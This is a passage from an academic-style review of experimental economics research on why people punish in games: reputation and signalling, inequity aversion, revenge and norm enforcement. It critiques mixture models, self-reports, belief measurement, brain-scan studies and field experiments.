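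Kurzban and colleagues inferred that victims' taste for punishment hardly depends on an audience, while onlookers punish largely when others can see. This inference is plausible, but it rests on comparing two experiments with different games, stakes and participants. No experiment described here varied both what the experimenter knew and whether the punisher was the victim. Evidence on anonymity from giving games is also mixed. In 1994, Hoffman and colleagues found that most people gave nothing when the experimenter could not know what they gave, but Bolton and colleagues later tested the effect of anonymity directly and found no evidence for it.

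### Punishment as a signal of trustworthiness

Onlookers who punish have reason to care about an audience if punishing makes others trust them. In 2016, Jordan, Hoffman, Bloom and Rand proposed that punishing does earn trust, because the same incentives encourage people to cooperate and to punish selfishness. Someone whose friends reward cooperation may also gain when other people become less selfish, and so loses less overall by punishing. Suppose that, after counting all such benefits, punishing costs a trustworthy person £3 and an untrustworthy one £7, and that being chosen as a partner is worth £5. Only the trustworthy person gains by punishing, so observers can treat punishment as a reliable signal of trustworthiness.

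Helping should signal trustworthiness better than punishing does, because it is closer to what a partner wants and nobody can mistake it for spite. So if people punish partly to look trustworthy, they should punish less when they can also help. Those who help have already shown that they are trustworthy, and those who refuse will look selfish whether or not they punish.

Jordan and Rand (2019) summarised the 2016 experiments in *Signaling when no one is watching*. When punishment was the only available signal, observers trusted punishers more, and punishers did behave in a more trustworthy way. When people could also share money with somebody, punishment was much less informative about their trustworthiness, and fewer of them punished. The chance to share does not make the offence any less selfish, so the fall in punishment is good evidence that some third-party punishment depends on its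 value as a signal.

Onlookers could also punish to show that they retaliate when mistreated. Krasnow and colleagues (2016) set out this deterrence hypothesis, in which people intervene for others because of a psychology that evolved to discourage mistreatment of themselves. Sharing money does not show that a person will retaliate, so people whose only aim is deterrence should not punish less when they can also share. A wish to look trustworthy therefore fits the 2016 results on sharing better, although some punishers may want both reputations.

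Punishment is still an ambiguous signal. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* found that being observed made people invest more in both punishing and helping, but especially in helping, and that observers preferred helpers by a wider margin. In *Why we don't always punish*, participants were more willing to choose a partner who had punished as an onlooker than one who had punished as a victim, yet 82 per cent preferred onlookers who compensated the victim instead. Punishment is also a weaker signal when punishers profit from it. When Alam and Rai (2025) paid onlookers to punish in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, the targets then contributed less to others.

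### Habits carried into anonymous games

People punish even when nobody can identify them, but this punishment may still have something to do with reputation. The main reason to think so, mentioned in the first section, is that people may bring habits into the experiment from everyday life, where punishing can affect their reputation.

People who punish in an anonymous game may doubt that it is really anonymous. If someone sees a 5 per cent chance of exposure and values a reputation for punishing at £3, the expected benefit is 15 pence, which is more than the 10-pence fee in the taking game. Or they may never consider whether anyone is watching. Jordan and Rand argued that it can be sensible to assume one's reputation is at stake without checking, because checking takes effort and people who seem calculating may lose the trust of others.

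The second of these reasons may not apply to punishment. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, found that people who helped without first checking the cost to themselves tended to be more trustworthy, but this was not true of punishers. But checking the cost of punishing is not quite the same as checking who is watching, and the effort of checking would be a reason for the habit in any case.

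Jordan and Rand tested the habit by giving some people in anonymous games a chance to share money with a third person. In four experiments with 6,076 participants, people punished more when they could not share. Punishing had no real reputational value in these games, so the chance to share could not have changed that value. In seven more experiments with 8,440 participants, people also reported more outrage at selfishness when they could not share.

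People who declined to share might have punished less because they felt hypocritical or sympathised with the selfish player. If so, the chance to share should not have affected punishment by those who took it. Jordan and Rand estimated who was likely to share and found some evidence against this explanation. They also found that the chance to share had a larger effect on punishment by people who tend not to deliberate, but only in the anonymous games. In experiments with 3,422 participants whose reputations were at stake, the effect was no larger for these people than for others. This fits the idea that careful thinkers respond to reputation when it matters, while others respond to it out of habit.

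A concern for self-image might produce some of the same results, because somebody who has just shared money may feel less need to prove their decency to themselves by punishing. The experiments also show only that habit affects how much people punish, not that it accounts for all anonymous punishment. If 30 per cent punished without a chance to share and 25 per cent with one, the 25 per cent who still punished could have some other motive.

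Fehr and others have long interpreted anonymous punishment as evidence of a real preference. Crockett and colleagues concluded from hidden punishment that people want to reduce the payoffs of norm violators. Their participants had passed a quiz about who would learn what, and they punished less when the trustee would not find out, so they were paying some attention to the audience. But the hidden and open conditions differed only in what the trustee learned. Other players did not observe the punishment in either condition, so a habit of punishing to look good to bystanders would have had the same effect in both. The comparison with the computer's decisions does not exclude such a habit either, because a person who wants to look trustworthy has no reason to punish a trustee for what a computer did.

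The habit explanation fits the impunity game less well. If people automatically behaved as though others were watching, they should often refuse unfair offers even when the proposer keeps the money, since an observer would still see them stand up for themselves. Buskens and colleagues found a low refusal rate, which suggests that most people notice when a refusal has no effect. The higher rates in the 2009 experiments are more consistent with a habit.

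Part of the dispute comes from confusing motive with function. Even if anger at cheats evolved to protect reputations, an angry person still wants to hurt the cheat, and experience in a laboratory need not remove that desire. If people instead punish because of a learned rule of thumb, they should be able to unlearn it once they discover that nobody is watching.

Punishment that comes from such a rule should fade as people gain experience of anonymity, unlike punishment that comes from a preference. In the experiment by Abbink and colleagues, refusals that proposers did not see fell only from 24 to 21 per cent between the first and second halves of the session, which was not a statistically significant change. Johnson and colleagues had also found that people kept reducing random high incomes as they gained experience, although nobody could build a reputation. Both results favour a preference,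 but only weakly, because half an hour of anonymous play may not be enough to undo a habit of many years.

A better test would bring the same people back over several weeks and let them see each time that nobody had learned what they did. In each session, some of them, chosen at random, would also have a chance to share money. If people punished out of reputational habit, they should punish less from week to week, and the chance to share should gradually stop affecting how much they punish. If that effect disappeared but people kept punishing at a steady rate, reputational habit would be a poor explanation for the remaining punishment. A comparison group whose decisions others could see would help show whether any decline came from learning that nobody finds out or from boredom.

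## Many games per person and statistical models of mixed motives

In most of the theft games, each victim made a single decision and the researchers compared how many people punished in each condition. Among the American victims in Bone and colleagues' experiment, 27 per cent punished thieves who ended up better off than they did. With only one choice per person, researchers cannot tell whether 27 per cent of people always punish such thieves and the rest never do, or whether everyone punishes them 27 per cent of the time.

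Adding a second condition doesn't solve this if different people face each condition. In the same sample, 11 per cent punished thieves who were not ahead. The two rates could come from a population in which 11 per cent of people take revenge on any thief and another 16 per cent punish only when they have fallen behind. They could also come from a population in which everyone has some desire for revenge and some dislike of being behind, in varying amounts.

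Researchers can learn more by putting the same person in many situations. Two yes-or-no decisions allow four patterns of answers and twelve allow 4,096, so motives that lead to the same average rates can still lead to different patterns. But seeing the situations side by side may affect people's answers, as in the ultimatum games with different alternatives.

### Six taking games

Claessens and colleagues recruited representative samples of 1,014 people in the United Kingdom and 996 in the United States. Every participant played six taking games, two of which appeared in the first section. In each game, participants decided whether to punish a player who stole 20 pence and whether to punish one who did nothing, making twelve decisions in all. Punishing cost 10 pence and removed 30 pence from the target, except in Game D, where it removed 10.

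| Game | After the theft | If the participant punishes | What is special about the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 30 | 40, 0 | The thief is still poorer |
| B | 50, 50 | 40, 20 | The theft makes both players equal |
| C | 50, 50 | 40, 20 | As in B, but a computer decides on the theft |
| D | 50, 50 | 40, 40 | As in B, but the ratio is 1:1 |
| E | 50, 70 | 40, 40 | The thief gets ahead |
| F | 100, 90, 50 | 90, 60, 50 | The thief steals from a third player |

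The amounts are in pence, for the participant and then the thief. In Game F the last amount is the victim's.

The researchers defined nine strategies in advance, each specifying a choice for all twelve decisions. They counted a participant as following a strategy only if all twelve of the participant's choices matched it.

| Strategy | Games in which it punishes the thief | UK (per cent) | US (per cent) |
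|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrent | A, B, D, E | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Norm-enforcing | A, B, D, E, F | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Revenge | A, B, C, D, E | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Avoid disadvantageous inequity | E | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Egalitarian | E, F | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| Seek advantageous inequity | B, C | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Competitive | A, B, C, E, F | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Antisocial | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Never punish | None | 42.0 | 44.9 |
| No exact match | | 42.2 | 39.0 |

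In the same five games, the competitive strategy also punishes players who took nothing. The antisocial strategy punishes only those players, and does so in all six games.

Some pairs of strategies differ in a single decision. Deterrence and revenge differ only in Game C, because nobody can deter a computer. Deterrence and norm enforcement differ only in Game F, where somebody else is the victim. Game F also separates egalitarians from people who only mind having less than others, because the participant is already the richest player, but punishing reduces the total of the three gaps between players from 100 pence to 80.

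Overall, 59 per cent of participants matched a strategy exactly, and most of these never punished. Among the rest of this group, the two strategies that aim to reduce inequality were far more common than deterrence, norm enforcement and revenge combined. Claessens and colleagues concluded that punishers more often aimed to reduce inequality than to change behaviour.

The share of participants who matched a strategy is lower among punishers than the overall 59 per cent. Anyone who never punished matches a strategy automatically, so the unclassified participants must have punished at least once, apart from any whose answers the researchers dropped because they had misunderstood a game. That would make 1,137 punishers, of whom 321, or 28 per cent, matched a strategy. The motives of the other 72 per cent remain unknown.

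Some of these people had clear patterns that were not on the list. A fairly common one was to punish only the thief in Game F. Others punished every thief, including the one whose theft the computer had chosen. They look like norm enforcers who overlooked or ignored the computer's role, but punishing that one thief kept them out of the norm-enforcing group.

A few matches may also be mistakes. If people choose wrongly 5 per cent of the time, the rate assumed in the researchers' statistical model, some who mean never to punish will do so once by accident. About 2 per cent of the whole sample would punish by mistake in Game E alone, and so appear to be avoiding disadvantageous inequity. The egalitarian strategy requires punishing twice, so almost nobody would match it by mistake.

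### What the strategies reveal about motives

The choices do not establish the motives that the strategies are named after. Someone who cared only about stopping a thief from stealing from them again, and understood that the games were one-shot, would never have punished. Someone who wants to hit back at people who harmed them on purpose would punish in Games A, B, D and E and spare the computer's thief. Claessens and colleagues call exactly this strategy deterrent, but in the terms used here it is the pattern of intention-based reciprocity. Their revenge strategy is to retaliate for a loss even if nobody chose it.

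Victims also need a strong motive to match the deterrent, norm-enforcing or revenge strategy, because all three involve punishing at 1:1. Victims with a ρu between 1/3 and 1 would punish in Games A, B and E but not in Game D, so they would match no strategy. Bone and Raihani had found that at most 10 per cent of victims punished thieves at 1:1, so few people could have matched any of the three. The low counts therefore show that strong reciprocity is rare, but weaker reciprocity could still be common.

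Combined motives cause a different problem. In Game E, a victim with an α of 0.3 and a ρu of 0.2 values closing the gap at 6 pence and harming the thief at another 6, which together exceed the fee of 10. In the other games, this victim is not behind the thief and so does not punish. The victim's twelve answers therefore match the strategy of avoiding disadvantageous inequity, although that motive alone would not have led to any punishment.

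Someone motivated only by reciprocity could give the same answers. In Falk and Fischbacher's model, a theft is unkind only if it leaves the thief ahead of the participant, which happens only in Game E. A version of Game E in which a computer makes the choice would help distinguish the two motives, because people who object only to the inequality would still punish. Claessens and colleagues used a computer only where theft made the players equal.

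The design also leaves the pattern in Game F ambiguous, as Claessens and colleagues acknowledged. Game F is the only game with an onlooker, and the theft creates a 40 pence gap between thief and victim, the largest in the six games. People who punished only in Game F may have wanted to protect a stranger, or they may punish only when the gap is that large.

Competitive people might be undercounted too. To match the competitive strategy, they must punish the player in Game A who took nothing and has only 10 pence. If that player cannot lose more than 10, the punisher pays as much as the target loses and gains no advantage. A competitive participant who noticed this and so did not punish would have matched no strategy. But competition does not seem to explain most punishment of players who took nothing, since such punishment was no rarer in Game D, where punishing cannot improve anyone's relative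 position.

Another limitation, besides the omission of reputation, is that only 62 per cent of participants believed their decisions affected other people's money. Claessens and colleagues did not think this mattered, since people tend to behave similarly with real and hypothetical stakes. But participants who thought they would pay a real fee to fine an imaginary person had little reason to punish, so disbelief may have increased the number who never did. The researchers also asked participants for their reasons, which matched behaviour better for some strategies than for others.

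### A mixture model and the information it uses

To include the people who matched no strategy, Claessens and colleagues fitted a mixture model, which assumes that the population contains several types and estimates the share of each. The types were the nine strategies plus one of answering at random. The model allowed for mistakes by assuming a 95 per cent chance that a person gives the answer their strategy calls for.

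The equation printed in the article gives the probability of punishment in decision j as

θⱼ = Σₛ pₛ · πₛⱼ

Here pₛ is the share of people who follow strategy s, and πₛⱼ is the probability that a person following that strategy punishes in decision j. The model treats every answer as a separate draw with probability θⱼ.

For types that stay the same across games, one would expect a different calculation. The probability of person i's whole set of answers would be

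Lᵢ = Σₛ pₛ · Πⱼ P(yᵢⱼ | s)

where yᵢⱼ is the person's answer in decision j. This formula multiplies the twelve probabilities within each strategy before averaging over the strategies. The printed equation averages first, as if people picked a new strategy for each decision. The only data it can use are therefore the twelve average punishment rates in each country. It ignores which answers came from the same person, although that was the reason for asking everyone twelve questions.

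This criticism and the examples below are original and apply to the equation as printed. The problem does not arise if the code that Claessens and colleagues published on GitHub uses the second formula.

Two imaginary populations show what the averages leave out. In one, 20 per cent of people are egalitarian and 80 per cent never punish. In the other, 20 per cent avoid disadvantageous inequity, 20 per cent punish only in Game F and 60 per cent never punish. The table gives the percentage who would punish thieves, assuming the same 5 per cent chance of a mistake.

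| | Egalitarians and never-punishers | Three separate types |
|---|---|---|
| Punish in Game E | 23 | 23 |
| Punish in Game F | 23 | 23 |
| Punish in any other single game | 5 | 5 |
| Punish in both E and F | 18 | 2 |

The two populations differ only in the last row, which the printed equation doesn't use. The equation implies that about 5 per cent will punish in both games, which is wrong for both populations. More participants would not help, because both populations would still have the same average rates.

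The strategy of punishing only in Game F was not in the original model, but the original strategies have the same problem. Suppose that 10 per cent of people are norm-enforcing and 10 per cent avoid disadvantageous inequity. If 10 per cent deterrent and 10 per cent egalitarian punishers replaced them, all twelve average rates would stay the same. A model fitted only to averages can distinguish these populations only through its prior, which is the set of assumptions about the shares made before using any data. The prior here mildly favours equal shares.

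The published estimates give some reason to suspect that this happened. They ranked never punishing as the most probable strategy, followed by egalitarianism, norm enforcement and seeking advantageous inequity. Yet only 2 of the 2,010 participants exactly matched the strategy of seeking advantageous inequity, while 129 matched that of avoiding disadvantageous inequity. With a 5 per cent error rate per decision, about 54 per cent of a strategy's followers should match it on all twelve decisions, so two matches would suggest about four followers. A model based on whole patterns could rank the strategy so high only if many unclassified people made choices closer to it than to any other strategy.

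Claessens and colleagues also reran the model with an added strategy, punishing only in Game F. As the table above shows, support for egalitarianism fell, while support rose for both the new strategy and avoiding disadvantageous inequity. These changes brought the estimates closer to the exact matches. They don't prove that the code used only averages, because a model of whole patterns would also change its estimates if an added strategy described some participants better. The researchers left the new strategy out of their later analyses, partly because earlier work had found that people who punish as onlookers often punish as victims too.

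When the researchers simulated 100 people with known strategies, the model recovered the right shares. This is evidence in the model's favour, but a model that relies on its prior can recover one set of shares and fail to recover another.

According to the model, more prosocial participants were more likely to be egalitarian or never to punish. But if the code follows the printed equation, the averages would show only that punishment rates in the various games change with prosociality, not that prosocial people more often punish in both E and F. This would not affect the exact matches, because they depend on all twelve of a person's answers. They are the better evidence that patterns sensitive to inequality outnumbered the others on the list.

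### A mixture of motives within each person

Another approach is to assume that everyone has the same set of motives and estimate how much each motive matters to each person. *The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) did this with 157 students in Beijing and then with 1,258 students online. Each participant was an onlooker with 50 tokens who saw how a dictator had divided 100 tokens with a recipient, and could pay either to punish the dictator or to help the recipient. A computer had generated the divisions, but few participants suspected deception.

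The divisions ranged from about 50/50 to 90/10. Intervening cost between 10 and 50 tokens, and each token spent changed the other person's payoff by 1.5 or 3. Combining these values gave 100 situations, and participants faced each one three times. On average, the students in Beijing helped 25 per cent of the time and punished 18 per cent. They intervened more when the division was more unequal, when intervening was cheaper and when each token had more effect.

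The model adds up what a person gains and loses by intervening. Suppose the dictator has kept 90 tokens, and the participant can spend 10 to take 30 from the dictator or, in another round, to give 30 to the recipient. Calculating with the model's formulas gives these changes in utility:

| What the participant cares about | Punish the dictator | Help the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Their own tokens | −10 | −10 |
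| Having less than others (α) | +20α | −10α |
| Having more than others (β) | +10β | +40β |
| The dictator having more than the recipient (γ) | +30γ | +30γ |
| The total that the other two have (ω) | −30ω | +30ω |
| The recipient having more than the dictator (κ) | 0 | 0 |

The rounds with helping are useful because, as the table shows, punishing and helping reduce the gap between the other two players by the same amount but have opposite effects on those players' total. A high ω can explain why someone helps much more readily than they punish. The weight κ matters only when intervening would leave the recipient ahead of the dictator, and it is negative for people who dislike that.

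The last two of the seven motives change how much the gap between dictator and recipient counts. The model multiplies the γ term by

2/(1 + e^(η · cost/50))

With an η (eta) of 5, the gap counts for 54 per cent of its size when intervening costs 10 tokens, and for about 1 per cent when it costs 50. One η applies to the gap that remains if the participant does nothing. Participants with a high value act as if the inequality hardly existed once fixing it becomes expensive. The other η applies to the gap left after they intervene, and if it is high, they act as if paying had solved the problem, even if it achieved little.

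It is debatable whether these terms represent motives. They describe how a person's attention to inequality changes with the price, and Wu and colleagues introduced them partly because they had seen this pattern in their first experiment. The terms would therefore be expected to fit that experiment, which makes the preregistered online experiment the more important test. The full model was again the best of the original seven in that experiment.

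In the first of those seven models, people intervene at a fixed rate, and in the second they care only about their own tokens. The researchers then added the motives in five steps. They compared the models by AICc, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with every extra parameter. Each addition improved the score, and the full model was the best of the seven with a probability of more than 99.9 per cent in both experiments.

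This test is easy to pass. The full model has eight parameters, one for each of the seven motives and one for randomness, while the model of pure self-interest has only the randomness parameter. With 300 decisions per person, the standard formula penalises the full model by about 14.5 extra points. To offset this, the full model only has to assign the person's actual choices a probability that is on average 2.4 per cent higher than the self-interest model does. A model with the wrong motives could easily do so if its terms happen to correlate with those for the right motives.

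### What recovery tests can establish

Wu and colleagues also ran two kinds of test on simulated data. One of them, parameter recovery, checks whether fitting a model gives accurate estimates of its weights. Researchers simulate choices from known values of α, β and the other weights, fit the same model to those choices and compare the estimates with the true values. If simulated people with a high α are often estimated to have a high β instead, researchers can't use the experiment to tell the two apart.

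Model recovery checks whether the comparison picks the right model. Researchers simulate choices from each candidate model, then fit all the candidates to the simulated choices. Wu and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from each of their seven models, and the comparison never mistook data from a simpler model for data from the full one. Flexibility alone therefore does not explain the full model's success with real participants.

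A model might be easy to distinguish from its rivals even if two of its weights are impossible to separate from each other. Wu and colleagues concluded from their tests that the seven motives were distinguishable, which is plausible given the variety of situations.

The researchers found that some weights were correlated across participants. People with a high β tended to have a high γ, for instance, and people with a high γ tended to discount inequality more when they did nothing. To test whether the model caused these correlations, the researchers shuffled the estimated weights among participants, simulated new choices and fitted the model again. The correlations mostly disappeared, so they probably reflect real differences between people.

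The shuffled data are less informative about participants who hardly ever intervened. Nearly half of the students in Beijing refused to intervene unless it was very cheap, and Wu and colleagues called them rational moralists. Someone who refuses 300 times out of 300 might not care about inequality, or might care but discount it heavily at every price. Shuffling gives such people a mixture of other participants' weights, so many of them would intervene often enough for the model to measure their motives.

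### Motives missing from the list

Neither recovery test can show that a list of motives is complete, because all the simulated people have motives from the list. Wu and colleagues recognised that the true model was unlikely to be among their candidates. This is partly why they preferred AICc to another common score, which is based on the assumption that the true model is included. They also noted that they had not examined reputation, deterrence, reciprocity or norms other than equal sharing.

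In the online experiment, adding a new candidate model changed the result. After seeing the data, Wu and colleagues added a model in which people follow simple rules, such as responding only to the price. It described 39 per cent of participants better than the full list of motives did. The researchers attributed this to inattention, and these participants had done worse on attention checks. But 72 of them always helped and never punished, which could reflect either a lack of effort or a firm objection to harming people.

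Even where the model fits well, its labels for the motives may be wrong. The weight γ is meant to measure a dislike of inequality between other people, but it could also reflect a wish to enforce a rule of equal sharing. Every unequal division in the experiment favoured the dictator, who had apparently chosen it, so onlookers with either motive would punish and help in the same rounds. Other experimenters had included generous or random divisions, which could help separate the two motives.

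The model also leaves out spite. A spiteful person would prefer the other players to have less in total, which means a negative ω, but the model does not allow ω to fall below zero. If such a person punished often and never helped, another weight would have to account for this, most likely α, since in the example above a high α favours punishing and discourages helping. The estimates would then wrongly describe a person who enjoys taking money away as someone who hates having less than others.

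Wu and colleagues also used the weights from Beijing, without fitting them to the new data, to simulate earlier experiments, and reproduced the finding that victims punish more than onlookers. This match does not show why victims punish more, because the simulation assumed that victims stop caring about other players' total payoff (ω = 0). For an onlooker, this concern makes a fine of f less attractive by ωf, so removing it makes punishing more attractive by ωf. Adding a desire for revenge with ρu equal to ω would have had exactly the same effect. The simulation would therefore fit equally well if victims kept their concern for the total payoff but also wanted revenge.

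Researchers can check how easily a model's estimates misidentify motives in this way by simulating people with a motive the model omits. For instance, they could simulate victims who want revenge and fit the seven-motive model to their choices. If the model fitted badly, a good fit to real victims would be some evidence against revenge. If it fitted well and the simulated victims' estimated α or γ was high, the same estimates from real people could not show that they dislike inequality.

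## Self-reports, measured beliefs and observations outside the laboratory

The simplest way to find out why somebody punished is to ask. In two of the experiments described earlier, researchers did this after participants had made their choices, then compared the answers with the choices.

### Stated reasons

After the games with open and hidden punishment, Crockett and colleagues asked punishers to rate, on a five-point scale, how far deterrence and retribution had motivated them. Deterrence averaged 3.06 and retribution 1.75. The researchers also measured both motives from behaviour towards trustees who had returned nothing. They measured deterrence by how much more someone spent on punishment when the trustee would find out about it, and retribution by how much more someone spent on hidden punishment when the trustee, rather than the computer, had made the choice.

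People who said they wanted to deter spent more when the trustee would find out (r = 0.42). But ratings of retribution were unrelated to retributive spending (r = 0.02) and predicted nothing else about how people punished. Crockett and colleagues suggested that people may lack insight into their motives or be reluctant to admit unflattering ones.

The data may also be too limited to show a link. The average rating of retribution was near the bottom of the scale, so the ratings probably varied little, which would make any correlation hard to detect. Although 111 men played the punisher, the published p-values for the two correlations correspond to a sample of about 45. With a sample that small, the true correlation for retribution could be anywhere from −0.28 to 0.31.

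Claessens and colleagues asked participants to explain their behaviour in their own words and then to rate a list of reasons. According to their mixture model, people who reported wanting to enforce a norm, equalise payoffs, get ahead or never punish were more likely to follow the matching strategy. The links were unclear for deterrence, revenge and avoiding disadvantageous inequity. Only 15 participants matched the deterrent strategy exactly and 11 the revenge strategy, so the unclear links for these two are weak evidence that people lack self-knowledge. The unclear link for avoiding disadvantageous inequity is more surprising, because that strategy was far more common.

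The two studies measured deterrence differently, which may explain why they seem to disagree about it. To match Claessens and colleagues' deterrent strategy, people had to punish every deliberate theft from themselves, at any price, in one-shot games. Someone who sincerely wanted to deter theft might not have done that.

Self-reports can also reveal something about people who never punish. In Claessens and colleagues' sample, 72 per cent of these people said they would have reduced somebody's bonus if doing so had been free. Their choices show only that any motive they had to punish was worth less to them than the fee.

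A stated reason is stronger evidence of a motive when punishers with other motives would give it less often. Suppose that, given a punisher's choices, inequity aversion and spite are equally likely. If 60 per cent of inequity-averse punishers and 20 per cent of spiteful ones say they wanted equal payoffs, this answer raises the probability of inequity aversion from 50 to 75 per cent. If spiteful punishers give the answer just as often because it sounds respectable, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

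The timing of a self-report also matters. Someone who has just punished in the two games where punishment reduced inequality can infer from their own choices, as a researcher would, that they wanted equality. Their report then adds no evidence beyond those choices. It would be more convincing if it predicted choices they had yet to make. For example, a researcher could ask victims why they punished a richer thief and then present them with a poorer one. A learner could reasonably rely on stated reasons that had passed such a test, as long as the people it was learning from had no stronger incentive to flatter themselves than the people tested.

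### What people expect

Choices depend on what people expect as well as on what they want. Manski (2004) argued in *Measuring Expectations* that economists usually deal with this by assuming that people's expectations are correct, an assumption they have trouble defending. He recommended asking people to state their expectations as probabilities.

One of his examples is the proposer in an ultimatum game. Many proposers offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people prefer fairness. Manski imagined two kinds of proposer. One wants as much money as possible, and the other wants the product of the two players' payoffs to be as large as possible, which is a strong form of fairness. Each might have any of three beliefs about the chance that an offer will be accepted. With $10 to divide, they would make these offers:

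| What the proposer wants | Chance rises from 50% at $0 to 100% at $5 | Chance rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $5 | Chance rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most money for themselves | $2.50 | $5 | $5 |
| The largest product of payoffs | $5 | $5 | $6.67 |

Four of the six types offer half, and two of those four are selfish. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* describes a way to study such games without assuming that players' expectations are correct. The method generally gives only a range for each type's share.

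In *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population using Experimental Decisions*, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) followed Manski's advice with a representative sample of Dutch adults. In their ultimatum game, 377 proposers chose how to divide €10 and then estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each possible offer. The researchers fitted one model that used these estimates and another that assumed proposers knew the true acceptance rates.

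The inferred preferences depended heavily on the assumption about beliefs. The two models gave very different predictions for a dictator game, where nobody can refuse and only preferences should matter. The model that assumed correct expectations predicted that 67 per cent of dictators would give nothing, while the model that used measured expectations predicted 7 per cent, the actual figure. A likely reason is that the true acceptance rates make nearly equal offers profitable. Responders accepted €4.50 93 per cent of the time and €3 only 32 per cent of the time, so a selfish proposer who knew this would expect to earn €5.12 from offering €4.50 and €2.24 from offering €3. Researchers who use a model that assumes proposers know these rates can therefore mistake fairness for self-interest.

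Measured beliefs can depend on how the question is worded. Proposers predicted fewer acceptances when Bellemare and colleagues asked how many people would accept than when they asked how many would refuse. People may also hold beliefs that suit their preferences, so the researchers estimated beliefs and preferences together instead of treating them as independent.

Measuring beliefs also did not show which social motive led people to refuse offers. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledged that other theories of fairness might fit their data equally well. Some of the refusals are hard to attribute to inequity aversion as Fehr and Schmidt defined it. About 45 per cent of responders said they would refuse an offer of the whole €10, which requires a β above 1, the limit Fehr and Schmidt set. Bellemare and colleagues cite experiments in which Hennig-Schmidt, Li and Yang filmed groups discussing such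 offers. Some people rejected very generous offers for moral reasons, such as not wanting to lose face, or because they thought they would never receive such an offer.

### Beliefs about the offender

Bellemare and colleagues measured only proposers' beliefs. A responder who refuses an offer knows what each player will get, so beliefs about payoffs cannot explain the refusal. But reciprocity also depends on what the punisher thinks the other person intended.

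Suppose a victim in the taking game believes the theft was deliberate with probability d. If an accident is not unkind at all, the gain from punishing becomes ρduf − c, and the victim punishes if ρdu is above 1/3. A victim with a ρu of 0.6 who thinks an accident and a deliberate theft are equally likely would spare the thief. One with a ρu of 0.4 who is sure the theft was deliberate would punish. A researcher who looked only at their choices would conclude that the second victim was more vengeful. Changing the fee or the fine would not correct the mistake, because ρ and d appear only as a product.

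Experimenters usually try to fix d by telling participants who made the decision, but participants may overlook this or not believe it. If Claessens and colleagues had asked participants who was responsible for the theft that the computer chose, the answers would have helped separate punishers who blamed the player from those who did not care whose choice it was.

In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, the victim's choice can also depend on whether the victim thinks the thief expected a fine. A researcher would therefore have to ask victims what they think the thief thought, and people may find such questions hard to answer accurately.

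The victim's own expectations could also matter. Aina, Battigalli and Gamba (2020) describe a responder who is frustrated by a greedy offer, becomes angry and may refuse it. People are more frustrated when they expected better. If this frustration drives refusals, responders who expected half should refuse an offer of 20 per cent more often than responders who expected only 20 per cent. Inequity aversion predicts no difference, so asking responders what they expect before they see the offer would help distinguish the two explanations.

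### Messages and brain scans

If people punish to tell the offender something, they should punish less when they can say it in words. Xiao and Houser (2005), in *Emotion expression in human punishment behavior*, tested this with an ultimatum game over $20 in which some responders could send the proposer a written message along with their decision. When the offer was $4 or less, 12 of the 20 responders who could not write a message refused it, compared with 6 of the 19 who could. The messages were often angry. One responder who accepted $4 wrote, "You suck, you are lucky I'm broke!"

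The groups were small, and Xiao and Houser reported a p-value of 0.04 from a one-tailed test, which would be 0.08 with the more usual two-tailed test. If the effect is real, dislike of the payoffs alone cannot explain it, because writing a message does not change anyone's payoff. Responders who accepted after writing must have cared about something besides how the money was divided.

It is unclear why responders accept low offers more often when they can send the proposer a message. Xiao and Houser suggested that expressing anger might make responders feel better, that a message of disapproval might be a cheaper form of punishment, or that it might let responders accept a low offer without seeming to accept an inferior position. The second explanation fits both revenge and norm enforcement, since a rebuke can hurt the proposer and also remind them of a rule. The third is closer to reputation-seeking.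 There is some evidence that messages hurt. Crockett and colleagues cite experiments in which dictators gave more when they knew the recipient would write to them. In Xiao and Houser's experiment, however, proposers knew about the messages and made much the same offers as before.

Brain scans might seem to show a motive more directly. *The Neural Basis of Altruistic Punishment* (2004), by de Quervain, Fischbacher and colleagues, reports the trust experiment described in Fehr and Schmidt's survey, in which investors with more activity in a reward-related brain area paid more to punish. The researchers scanned 14 men who had each sent all their money to a partner and received nothing back. In different rounds, punishment cost the investor money, was free for the investor, or was symbolic and cost neither player anything. In a fourth condition, a random device had made the partner keep the money,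 and punishment again cost the investor money.

The caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, was more active when investors could really punish a partner who had chosen to keep the money than in the symbolic and random conditions. de Quervain and colleagues concluded that people expect satisfaction from punishing. They also recognised that this satisfaction might arise because investors feel bad about a cheat who ends up unpunished and much richer than they are, or because they feel good about seeing justice done.

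The men's choices alone count against inequity aversion and spite as complete explanations, since 12 of the 14 paid to punish a deliberate betrayal and only 3 paid to punish one decided by a random device. Comparing the scans from these two conditions supports the same conclusion. The scans do not separate revenge from norm enforcement, because in every deliberate betrayal the investor was the victim and the partner had broken a norm.

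Inferring a feeling from activity in one brain area is also risky. Crockett and colleagues point out that the striatum responds to rewards people expect in the distant future, so its activity might reflect the hope of deterring cheats. It sometimes responds to unpleasant outcomes too. *Helping or punishing strangers* reports activity in the striatum both when onlookers punished an unfair player and when they helped the victim. The striatum may respond to any action that someone finds worthwhile, for whatever reason.

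Signs of reluctance do not identify the motive either. *Psychological asymmetry between punishment and reward in social dilemmas* (2025) reports brain activity suggesting that people feel more conflict when they punish non-cooperation than when they reward cooperation. That conflict could be between anger and the cost of punishing, or between a duty to enforce a rule and a dislike of hurting people. Brain scans would be more useful in experiments that already separate the motives, such as by comparing open with hidden punishment.

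### Punishment outside the laboratory

Field studies avoid the worry that people punish only because a laboratory game gives them the option. In experiments published in 2014 and 2016, Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach staged norm violations, such as littering, in public places. Some strangers confronted the violator, and some withheld help when the violator later needed it.

Staging the violation avoids a problem with real offenders, who may choose victims and places where they expect no trouble. The people involved were strangers who would probably never meet again. Littering doesn't make the litterer richer than anyone else, so a dislike of unequal payoffs is an unlikely reason to object to it. Someone who objects might still be enforcing a norm, trying to impress other passers-by or just annoyed at the mess.

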